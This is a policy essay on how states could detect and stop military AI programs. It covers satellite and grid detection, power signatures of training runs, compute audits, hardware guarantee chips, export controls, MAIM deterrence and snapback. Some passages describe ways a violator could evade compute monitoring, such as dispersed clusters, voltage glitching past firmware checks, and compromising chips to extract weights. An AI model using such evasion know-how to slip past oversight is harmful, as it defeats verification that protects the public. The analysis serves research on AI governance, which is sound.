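Cooling adds another 30 to 110 per cent, although servers usually draw about 80 per cent of their rated power. Each newer chip draws more power than an H100, but a state needs fewer of them, so the same training run now takes roughly half the electricity.

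A site of this size is hard to hide. Its power lines, which the draft treaty compares to those of an aluminium smelter, are visible even in public satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW. A data centre of that size needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A 1 MW data centre can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100 kW one fits in a shipping container. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. If the owner is actively hiding the site, the paper cannot rule out that even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go undetected.

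Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. The draft treaty would let owners keep up to 16 H100s without registering them. Parshall calculates that such a cluster would use about 26 kW with cooling, as much as 20 American households, and would run day and night, while most businesses use far less power after closing. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year. The power company cut the theft by more than 80 per cent by comparing the electricity it sent down each line with what its customers' meters recorded.

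Chips that share a meter with a large factory are much harder to find. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios, finding hidden networks of small clusters would take roughly 30,000 physical inspections a year, about as many as the American workplace safety agency carries out now. There are fewer places to hide a single cluster of 20,000 H100s, since only about fifty American industrial sites use enough electricity to mask it.

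However, the Canadian utility was looking for thieves, and its government wanted it to find them. A government with a secret military program can keep its utilities' records from foreigners. Grid analysis should therefore help states police their own companies more than it helps them watch each other, unless an agreement gives inspectors access to the data. Electricity records, like satellite images, would not show whether a site was doing military work, although its location on a military base would be a strong hint.

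### Recognising a training run

Inspectors could learn more with a power meter at the site. During training, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for this rhythm in simulated readings in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). When the operator did nothing to hide it, they could detect at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A day contains 288 such periods, so an honest data centre would cause about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues then combined a whole day's readings and detected at least 87 per cent of the best-disguised runs, with false alarms for one honest operator in a thousand.

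The researchers have not yet tested the method on readings from a real data centre, and other work with a regular cycle can trigger a false positive. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats as open the related question of how much hidden computing a power reading can rule out.

Cloud companies' logs and bills are another source. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits that would estimate each customer's use with a simple formula:

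computing used = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of use

By this formula, 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The most powerful models of 2024 took around 10²⁵ to train (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). Arden rents its chips in three countries, so auditors would have to add up the logs of several companies and realise that the customers were connected. The proposal also calls for reports only twice a year. That may be enough for the proposal's purpose, which is to enforce American export rules, but a 90-day run could end before anyone read the first report.

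Inspectors also need to know whether the logs are accurate. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest repeating a sample of the logged work on computers that both sides trust and comparing the results. Devices on the cables between chips could also record the data the chips exchange. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster, but this cannot help with undeclared clusters.

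These checks could in principle reveal a military purpose. Baker and colleagues mention a possible rule against large models specialised for military use. Inspectors might enforce it by looking for weapons data in the training material. Baker and colleagues add that small models are often good enough for narrow military tasks. Their methods cover work that takes thousands of chips several months, so inspectors using them could miss an army that downloaded a general model and trained it for another week.

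### People who know the purpose

An insider can say what a program is for, as Vladimir Pasechnik did with the Soviet biological weapons program. Large models take many people to build, and any of them might do the same. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably omit many builders, suppliers and maintenance workers. An agreement could let inspectors meet such people regularly in private, so that a potential whistleblower would not stand out. It could also reward whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues describe three who received $83 million from the American securities regulator for exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch.

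A soldier who reports a secret weapons program risks prison or worse, and would probably have to leave the country to spend any reward. Armies can also restrict a project to a small group of vetted people, and Baker and colleagues warn that this will get easier as AI takes over more of the engineering. Staff are therefore a more useful source on big new programs than on small ones that adapt an existing model.

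### Examining models and weapons

Outsiders usually learn of a secret model only if someone leaks it, a spy steals it or the state uses it. If a state declares a model, others can test it. Some chips can already run an agreed test on a model without showing its weights to the tester, and Britain's AISI has tried this with the AI company Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could break into current versions of these chips. Scher and Thiergart add that the tester must be sure the state will use the same model it submitted.

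Inspectors can tell some missiles apart by measuring them, but no comparable measurement shows what an AI model might do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the INF Treaty distinguished the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, by measuring the neutrons that the warheads gave off. Researchers are developing methods to interpret the numbers inside AI models, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

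Inspecting a weapon's software raises similar problems. Suppose a treaty requires a person to approve every drone strike, and Belmar inspects one of Arden's drones. The software recognises a target and then waits for an approval signal before it fires, so the drone passes. Even without changing the software later, Arden could break the treaty by having another program send the approval. The signal arrives by radio, and the drone would react the same way whether a soldier or a program had sent it. To find out which had sent it, Belmar would have to watch Arden's control rooms during a war.

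CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed ways to make weapons inspections more useful. Inspectors could examine only the parts that control the use of force and check that no AI chip can operate them, which would keep the rest of the weapon secret. They could also record a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the weapon's software, and calculate it again on a later visit. A different code would show that the software had been altered.

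These measures suit a rule that AI must have no connection to the trigger. They are less helpful if AI may choose the targets and a person must approve them, as in the Arden treaty. Armies also routinely update their software, and each update would change the code and require a new inspection. The hash also does not reveal what the software does. An inspector could read every number in the drone's image-recognition model and still not know whether it would mistake a school bus for a missile launcher.

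### Which methods are ready

Some of these methods need only permission, while others need years of work.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 MW | Available without the state's consent |
| Customs, sales and bank records | Who bought the chips | Available to governments that hold the records |
| Spies, interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation, including its purpose | Available, but of uncertain reliability |
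| Inspections and chip counts | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Available with the state's consent |
| Power-grid analysis | Undeclared sites with heavy electricity use | Utilities do similar work; needs their data |
| Power meters at data centres | Whether chips are training a model | Tested on simulated data |
| Network recorders and repeated samples of work | Whether the logs are true | Needs further development |
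| Reports from the chips themselves | Where the chips are and what they have run | Needs more secure chips |
| Inspections of weapons software | Whether AI can control the use of force | Proposed; technical feasibility uncertain |

Harack, Trager and colleagues made a similar assessment in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They thought that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. They expected the same effort to improve verification for AI-enabled weapons only from "very limited" to "limited". Scher and Thiergart are less worried about the missing technology, because physical access can often take its place, for example when inspectors can enter a data centre and ask to see the code.

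Baker and colleagues point out that a state will choose whichever violation the inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would detect 95 per cent of false logs but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, a careful violator would build a hidden data centre. The probability of detection in the inspection game would then be 0.3, however good the logs were. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that most proposals focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding unknown ones.

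### What else an inspector would learn

The most revealing methods require a state to give its rivals access. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because the access a state must allow to show that it is complying may also expose secrets that make it easier to attack. Arden and Belmar can agree only if the least access that would reassure Belmar is no more than the most that Arden could allow without endangering itself.

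In Iraq after 1991, the security services that hid weapons documents also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who searched their offices might have learned how to find him.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined how far the technology itself determines whether states can agree. They studied 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them, and rated each as high or low on distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability depended on whether the military version looks different from the civilian one, whether states develop and deploy it differently, and how quickly someone could convert the civilian version to military use. Integration depended on how many uses the technology has and how cheap it is, and they rated it separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy. Some technologies changed over time, which gave them 29 cases.

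| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites: agreements with little need for inspection | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: many agreements, with limited inspections or none |
| **Military version hard to distinguish** | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

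In the condition above, low distinguishability raises A, and high integration lowers S. Rockets illustrate the effect of distinguishability. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the Americans wanted inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles were kept in underground silos, which distinguished them from space rockets. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

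AI scores badly on both scales. Military and civilian developers use the same chips and methods and often the same models, and converting a model from one use to the other may take only brief further training. Armed forces use AI for tasks ranging from paperwork to targeting, and much of the economy uses it too, so an inspector checking one model might learn about many other weapons and products. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect attempts to limit military AI capabilities to fail, and suggest that states regulate behaviour instead. They concede that others could then respond only after the damage was done.

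Their prediction is an extrapolation, because AI was not one of the 24 technologies. They left out technologies, such as electricity, that only improve other weapons. Only five of their cases were both hard to distinguish and widely used, and one of those, biotechnology, did produce a treaty, though without inspectors. They also rate each technology as a whole. A limit on all large training runs, civilian and military, would lower A because inspectors would not need to tell the two apart. Tests that return only a pass or a fail could raise S, because inspectors would never see the weights. Baker and colleagues note that data centres' locations are less sensitive than their contents, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

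### Is verification hopeless?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think that no such scheme can work between rivals. They argue that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a hacking campaign at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They also think that no inspector or ceiling could control computing time, weights, engineers or electricity, and that China would cheat while American courts made the United States comply. (A footnote credits Anthropic's model Claude with writing most of the section on verification, which Dodge and Hochberg then edited.)

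They are right that a model's purpose can change without leaving a trace. But both the brief and the hacking campaign depend on a model that someone had to train, usually on thousands of chips, and a rule could apply to that training. They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips. This would not need China's consent, but someone would still have to know where the chips go. They admit that current controls leak, and cite a case in Singapore in which three men faced charges over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.

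Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, even though they assume that states can spread training over many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly and that armies use AI for secret work. They note that cryptography already lets computers worldwide check digital claims. This is encouraging, but internet cryptography mostly protects two honest parties from outsiders, while an arms inspector faces a party that may be lying. Their forecast also depends on governments paying for new equipment and letting rivals help install it. They are nearly as pessimistic as the sceptics about the software in weapons.

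But deterrence does not require perfect verification. With the heavy penalty in the earlier example, inspectors needed to catch only about one violation in three, even though the violator kept most of its program. Existing methods might detect a new cluster of 100,000 chips that often, but they would probably fall far short of that rate if an army spent a week adapting a downloaded model.

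## Could a military AI program be stopped once it was found?

Suppose Belmar has found Arden's cluster, worked out what the army is training there and persuaded its allies. It could ask Arden's suppliers to stop selling chips, let the licences on installed chips run out, or attack the data centre. If the work runs on machines owned by Belmar's companies, Belmar could order those companies to stop it. These measures remove different parts of the program, and some are far too slow to interrupt a 90-day training run.

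| Means | What it removes | How fast it works | Who must consent | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Future chips | Years | Supplier countries | Installed chips, weights, staff |
| Chips that need a licence | The use of installed chips | Days to months | The state that installs them, in advance | Staff, methods, other chips |
| Sabotage or cyberattack | Time and some equipment | Hours to weeks, once prepared | Nobody | Saved copies, most of the chips |
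| Air or missile strike | A building and the chips in it | Hours | Nobody | Saved copies, staff, other sites |
| Order to a domestic company | A service or a customer's access | Days | Nobody outside the government | Nearly everything |

### Withholding the chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow its military use of AI. An exporter needs a licence whether or not anyone suspects the buyer, so the controls work without anybody having to detect a program. They also avoid having to tell military work from civilian work, because they deny chips to both. Baker and colleagues consider that a drawback, since the American controls cover more than a dozen countries and affect harmless uses as well as military ones.

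Smugglers get around export controls on chips. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that they had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. That many chips could have filled one very large cluster, though they probably went to many smaller ones. On 8 December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Controls also depend on what the supplier's government is willing to sell. The same day, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25 per cent of the proceeds.

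China also makes its own chips, though not enough of them. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some analysts expected several times as many, because Huawei had obtained a stock of parts from TSMC through an intermediary. Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was about six months behind the United States in AI in 2025. That suggests the controls have not kept China from building strong models, but nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls.

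The effect on China's armed forces looks smaller still. Reuters reported in October 2025, based on patents, tenders and research papers, that institutes linked to the Chinese military were still using Nvidia chips, though it could not tell whether they had bought the chips before the controls began. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A small effect is roughly what one would expect, because the last stages of training a modest model can take only a few days on 64 chips, and customs services are unlikely to keep so few chips from an army.

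Export controls work better against an army that wants to train a leading model from scratch, but they take years to have an effect. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced training 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one comes out. A state that lost its supplier could therefore keep training near-leading models for about three years, and use its chips for smaller jobs until they broke. Scher and Thiergart point out that the controls also help by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to agree before inspectors can account for most of the chips.

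### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Chipmakers could affect chips that a state has already installed only if they had built in some means of control before selling them. A built-in mechanism could report what the chip has been doing, which would help with detection but leave other governments to decide on a response. It could also stop certain work directly by blocking it unless it was authorized.

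*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that could both reveal a military AI program and stop it. The manufacturer would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a small second chip, the guarantee processor, and all data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through it. While thousands of chips trained a model together, each guarantee processor would count the operations on its own chip and sign a receipt for them. Other guarantee processors would combine the receipts into one signed statement with the detail removed, such as that the whole run took fewer than a certain number of operations. An inspector could check the signature without learning anything else about the model. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret key that the chip signs with, and it could also blow microscopic fuses to disable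 the AI chip permanently.

The guarantee processor could use the same count to block a run that exceeded a limit. It could also require a licence, so that the chip would work only until the licence expired and the authority could shut it down by not issuing another. The design uses licences rather than a remote stop signal because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the signal.

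How quickly this stops a program depends on how long the licences last. In the earlier example, Belmar and its allies reached a decision on day 80 of Arden's 90-day run. If licences lasted three months, Arden could finish on the one it already had, but if they lasted a week, its chips would stop by day 87 at the latest. By then Arden would have a saved copy of a nearly finished model, but the guarantee processors could have encrypted the weights so that only approved chips could run them. None of the other means of stopping a program offers this protection against copying, though the protection is also the easiest part of the system to defeat. Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a violator would have to compromise a large number of chips to train a forbidden model in secret, but perhaps only one to get a model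 out.

Refusal also needs better physical protection than reporting. For a chip that only reports, Petrie and Aarne think it is enough for tampering to leave marks that an inspector will find later. A state that has decided to break an agreement openly doesn't care about leaving marks, so a chip that enforces a rule has to disable itself before the attacker gets past the guarantee processor.

Even a perfect guarantee processor could not detect the purpose of the calculations it runs. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a user who searches a computer system for flaws. The chip cannot distinguish a user who means to repair the flaws from one who means to exploit them, and Arden used this ambiguity to excuse its power-grid model. The chips could enforce a limit on every large training run, or require several governments to approve each one, but they could not enforce a ban on military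 models alone.

The technology was far from ready when its designers described it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) called the devices "conceptual". Petrie and Aarne wanted them ready for large-scale use by 2027, but estimated that guarantee processors built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace unguarded chips in the most advanced work. If a leading chip maker had started in April 2025, when they published their report, this would have happened between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. A simpler licence could come as a firmware update, a change to the chip's built-in software. But the chip's maker would have to sign the update, and an attacker can sometimes bypass such checks by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment.

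American export rules issued in January 2025 required strict security in some foreign data centres that held advanced American models. Petrie and colleagues hoped this requirement would create the first demand for guarded chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was scrapping the rules.

### Why would a state buy a chip that others can switch off?

China has shown how it might react to chips that can be tracked or shut down remotely. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained a "backdoor" that would let outsiders do either. American legislators had recently proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches.

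The suspicion is reasonable. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rivals design the device together and justify every choice to each other. If trust is too low for that, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock unless the two processors agreed. They guess that this might raise the cost of the safeguards from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent.

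Even with a sound design, there is still the question of who issues the licences. If the United States alone issued them, it could shut down Chinese hospitals and banks during an unrelated dispute. The blocs could instead require several signatures on each licence, or each could hold a veto over much of the other's computing. They could also agree that small clusters would always work without a licence. But Aarne and Petrie describe a danger that grows with the system's reach. A state might discover a flaw that freed its own chips, veto the repair, and become the only country not bound by the rules. They think this possibility alone could lead important states to refuse to take part.

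A state that makes its own chips could also leave the system by producing unguarded ones. That would take time and other states would probably notice, so they would have some warning. If a government rejects enforcement altogether, Petrie and colleagues suggest using the devices only for reporting. This is the version states are most likely to accept, but they would still have to decide what to do after detecting a program.

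### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state can attack a rival's AI program without anyone's consent. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the threat of such attacks could keep the great powers from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

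1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate every other state, so its rivals have a very strong reason to prevent this.
2. The rivals can see such a project coming.
3. They can disable it in time, starting with covert sabotage and moving up through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.
4. They are willing to do so, because they expect the target's retaliation to cost them less than its success would.

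If all this is true and every government knows it, no government has a reason to start a program. The scheme concerns the most powerful models and hardly applies to drone software, which nobody would risk a war to stop.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that any state will gain such dominance. He expects advanced AI to arrive in many small steps and to improve some fields much sooner than others, so no single moment would justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney had earlier raised a similar doubt, noting that China was only months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to them in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the danger comes from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research entirely. A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming. They add that governments can't stake their security on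 the hope that this won't happen.

It is much less certain that rivals could detect a military AI program. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 for that reason. Arnold also worries about false alarms. For example, if China bought a large stock of chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack.

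Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without an exact threshold. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, and no rival has tried to find out. Like the original proposal, they also want governments to let each other verify more. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from a Californian research institute that favours halting advanced AI development, had already called that part of the proposal circular, because a state must be able to see violations to make a credible threat, but under MAIM it would need the threat to get the access that lets it see them. MIRI also expects developers to hand over research to AI gradually, with no obvious moment at which they cross the line. Arnold and MIRI have the stronger argument. A vague threat can protect a power grid because a blackout is obvious, but a gradual handover of research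 to AI could go unnoticed.

The dispute about timing depends on a forecast of how long a recursion would take. MIRI says it could be too quick for anyone to identify and stop, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Belmar needed 50 days to confirm and decide. At that pace, it would act far too late if the recursion took three weeks, but would have plenty of time if it took a year.

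An attack that comes in time may still only slow the project. MIRI notes that developers can restore the last good copy after sabotage, and can cut the power if malicious software starts destroying chips. Even Stuxnet, often the model for such an attack, left most of Iran's centrifuges intact. In war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

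Hendrycks and Khoja point to the developer's weaknesses. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, most laboratories have poor security, and an attacker could block the supply of leading chips for months or years. They are probably right about a single training run in a few known buildings, since the attacker would not have to hit every site in the country. Mazarr's objection applies once the developer spreads the work across many sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that many clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could train a large model together, and that a state hiding a forbidden run would use this method.

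*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the sabotage of nuclear programs in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea as precedents, but the results were mixed. Germany never got a bomb, though sabotage was only one of the reasons. Iran replaced its centrifuges, and North Korea now has nuclear weapons.

The weakest part of the scheme is its assumption about retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left room for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of such a response. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments grasp the stakes, and think gradually stronger attacks would give the target chances to back down. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program, but Iran could not respond with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China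 both could. Better defences could make things worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

Three RAND researchers, Mazarr among them, asked why the threat should deter anyone, since a government that goes ahead and is attacked loses about as much as one that gives up its project. This is Iklé's old objection to measures that only restore the balance. It is slightly too strong, because a bombed data centre also costs billions to replace, but that is a small penalty compared with the prize that MAIM assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even if it failed to deter. It would push a determined state towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on defence, and other states could infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate.

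Mazarr proposes nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would disperse and harden its own. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could interpret as a drastic escalation. Mazarr's plan would probably make a crisis less dangerous. But if China also dispersed and hardened its projects, the United States would find it almost impossible to stop a Chinese military AI program by force and would have to accept it or bargain over it.

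### An order to one's own company

Governments can stop an AI program far more easily within their own jurisdiction. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make the American company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models became available again on 1 July.

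The department knew whom to address, could find the models without a satellite, and could issue the order without allies' approval or any risk of war. A foreign government that wanted the same result would have had to persuade Washington, hack Anthropic or bomb American data centres.

Even so, the order only paused use of the models for 19 days, and Anthropic kept what it needed to bring them back. A government could go further and demand that a company delete a model, but it would have to trust or check that no copy was left. These were also commercial models. A government has little reason to shut down its own army's program, so this power mainly affects foreign programs that depend on its companies. Arden's army rents chips in three countries, and each of those governments could order the data centre's owner to drop the army as a customer. They would lose that option if the army moved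 the work to chips on its own bases.

### What is left when the data centre is gone

Suppose Belmar bombs the data centre on day 80 of the 90-day run and destroys every chip in it. If Arden last saved a copy of the model elsewhere on day 79, it has 11 days of training left. A second site with half as many chips could finish in 22 days.

The engineers would also keep what they learned from their experiments. The final training run seems to take only a small share of a developer's research computing, so a program that lost its model and every saved copy could repeat the run with a fraction of the original effort if its notes and code survived. Killing the staff would be a crime in peacetime and might not work anyway, since more than a thousand people are credited on Google's Gemini.

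Nuclear programs also kept their scientists after an attack, and Iraq built a much larger secret program after Israel destroyed Osirak. An AI program is harder to stop because its product can be copied. Iran's enriched uranium may have survived the 2025 strikes, but there is only one stock of it. Whoever finds it can remove it, and Iran cannot make more without working centrifuges. If Belmar seized one copy of Arden's weights, it would not know how many others existed.

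A data centre's chips may be harder to replace than an enrichment plant's centrifuges. Iran builds its own centrifuges, while very few countries can make advanced chips. A state that lost its main cluster and could not buy another might be unable to train a leading model for years, so an air strike would do far more lasting damage to a country under effective export controls than to one that could quickly reorder the chips.

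That country could still use the last model it had trained. A single server with eight advanced chips can run many large models, though not for many users at once. But the shortage of computing power would limit what the model could do on difficult work. In AISI's tests, models could complete much longer hacking tasks when they were given more computing power. An army left with a few servers could not run the model for that long on many targets.

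## How can an agreement tie detection to a response?

States could agree in advance on the consequences for a member that trains a forbidden model, so that they don't have to start debating them after discovering a violation, but states rarely settle consequences in advance. The IAEA noted in 1983 that states are reluctant to specify sanctions beforehand, and it expected sanctions to vary with the violator's geopolitical position and dependence on outside supplies.

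### Why governments leave the penalty open

Sanctions cost the country that imposes them money. The American law that required them after a nuclear test applied to both India and Pakistan in May 1998. By mid-July Congress had exempted credits for farm exports, because American growers were about to lose wheat sales to Pakistan.

A fixed penalty also applies to friendly countries. Congress tried to make aid to Pakistan conditional on the country having no nuclear bomb, but two presidents kept certifying that it had none while they needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

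Severe automatic penalties can lead officials to overlook what their monitors have found when the evidence is uncertain. A government that is 70 per cent sure of a violation can protest privately and ask questions, but it may prefer not to make a formal finding if that would automatically bring sanctions.

Finally, when a penalty is published, a state knows in advance what it would lose by cheating. It can then cheat with confidence if it expects to keep something worth more.

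### Commissions and the Security Council

Many bilateral treaties leave the response to a commission in which the two countries discuss complaints privately. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's commission had no judge and took no votes. It worked when the accused country gave up little by stopping. In 1975 the United States complained that the Soviet Union seemed to be testing an air-defence radar against missiles. The Soviet Union denied any violation, but the activity soon stopped. The commission failed to resolve the complaint about the radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the Soviet Union wanted to keep.

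Either country can also refuse to meet, as Russia did in November 2022 when it would not attend the commission of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia also stopped supplying data under the treaty, and in 2023 the United States responded by withholding some of the same kinds of data. It offered to resume sharing if Russia did, but Russia did not, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

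The IAEA has a more formal procedure. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 countries, none of which has a veto. The board can act if a violation is proven or if the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material is missing, so a state cannot avoid a finding by repeatedly turning inspectors away. But the agency's statute gives the violator a "reasonable time" to correct the violation and does not specify how long that is.

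The board then reports the matter to the UN Security Council, where sanctions need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. In June 2011 the board reported Syria over the reactor at al-Kibar, with Russia and China voting against, and the Council imposed no sanctions. The board found Iran in violation in September 2005, and the first UN sanctions followed fifteen months later. A military AI program in the United States, China or Russia would never lead to UN sanctions, because each country could veto sanctions on itself.

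### Snapback

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran found a way around the veto. The agreement lifted UN sanctions. Western governments feared that if Iran then cheated, Russia or China would veto new ones. Security Council Resolution 2231 therefore included a procedure known as snapback:

1. Any state taking part in the agreement could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". It did not need a majority, a court or the IAEA to agree.
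2. The notice started a 30-day clock, during which the Council was to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
3. To pass, that resolution needed nine votes and no veto.
4. If it had not passed after 30 days, the sanctions in six earlier resolutions applied again.

A veto ordinarily blocks sanctions, because the Council must vote to impose them. Under snapback, the Council had to vote to keep sanctions off, so a permanent member could bring them back by vetoing that vote. Britain, for example, could have done so even if the other fourteen members had objected. The agreement also provided for about 35 days of talks between the parties before a complaint went to the Council, so the full procedure took roughly 65 days.

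The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the agreement. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected the attempt, mostly on the ground that it was no longer a participant. The United States declared the sanctions restored anyway, and almost every other government ignored the declaration.

On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany sent their own notice. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes, too few to pass even without a veto. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also got four votes and failed. The sanctions, including an arms embargo, asset freezes and a ban on enriching uranium, returned at the end of 27 September,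 New York time.

The procedure worked as its designers intended, because Russia and China could not stop it from restoring the sanctions, but it could not make them enforce those sanctions. Both called the sanctions invalid, and China was by far the largest buyer of Iran's oil. The European Union restored its own sanctions within two days, but the United States had already restored its far heavier ones in 2018, so Iran had less left to lose. Iran then abandoned the inspections it had agreed earlier that month to resume.

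Two features of snapback made this outcome more likely. It restored all the sanctions at once, so the three governments could not start with a small penalty and keep the rest in reserve. The right to use it was also due to expire on 18 October 2025, so they had to act while negotiations were still possible or lose the threat.

An AI agreement could use the same reversed vote, but it would need a penalty to restore. For China, the obvious candidate is US chip export controls. The United States could relax them under an agreement, and they would return after a violation unless both countries voted against restoring them. That threat may be weakening. According to AsiaOne, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own supply. He also thought China was probably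 many years behind in chips, so the threat would still have some value for now.

### Who judges, how fast and with what penalty?

Daley proposes that the United States and China agree in advance on what would count as a significant breach of a deal to declare large training runs, and on the consequences. A joint technical secretariat would receive records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and request access if it found a discrepancy. A fast challenge procedure would address suspicious cases while training was still under way, and penalties would start small.

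Daley gives no deadlines for the challenge, but the Chemical Weapons Convention offers a possible model. A member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory with twelve hours' notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it within twelve hours. Snapback also uses a reversed vote, but it leads to a penalty rather than an inspection. Inspectors must get inside the site within 108 hours of reaching the country, which would be fast enough to interrupt most large training runs. However, no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, even when some openly accused others of cheating. A government that demands one reveals what it suspects, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

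Daley does not settle who would decide when the evidence is ambiguous. The two governments would have equal weight in the secretariat, so a dispute could end in deadlock. He proposes that they test the monitoring system together beforehand, with independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. A panel that both trust would assess the more sensitive results. These steps should reduce later arguments over what a reading means, but a government could still reject an embarrassing conclusion.

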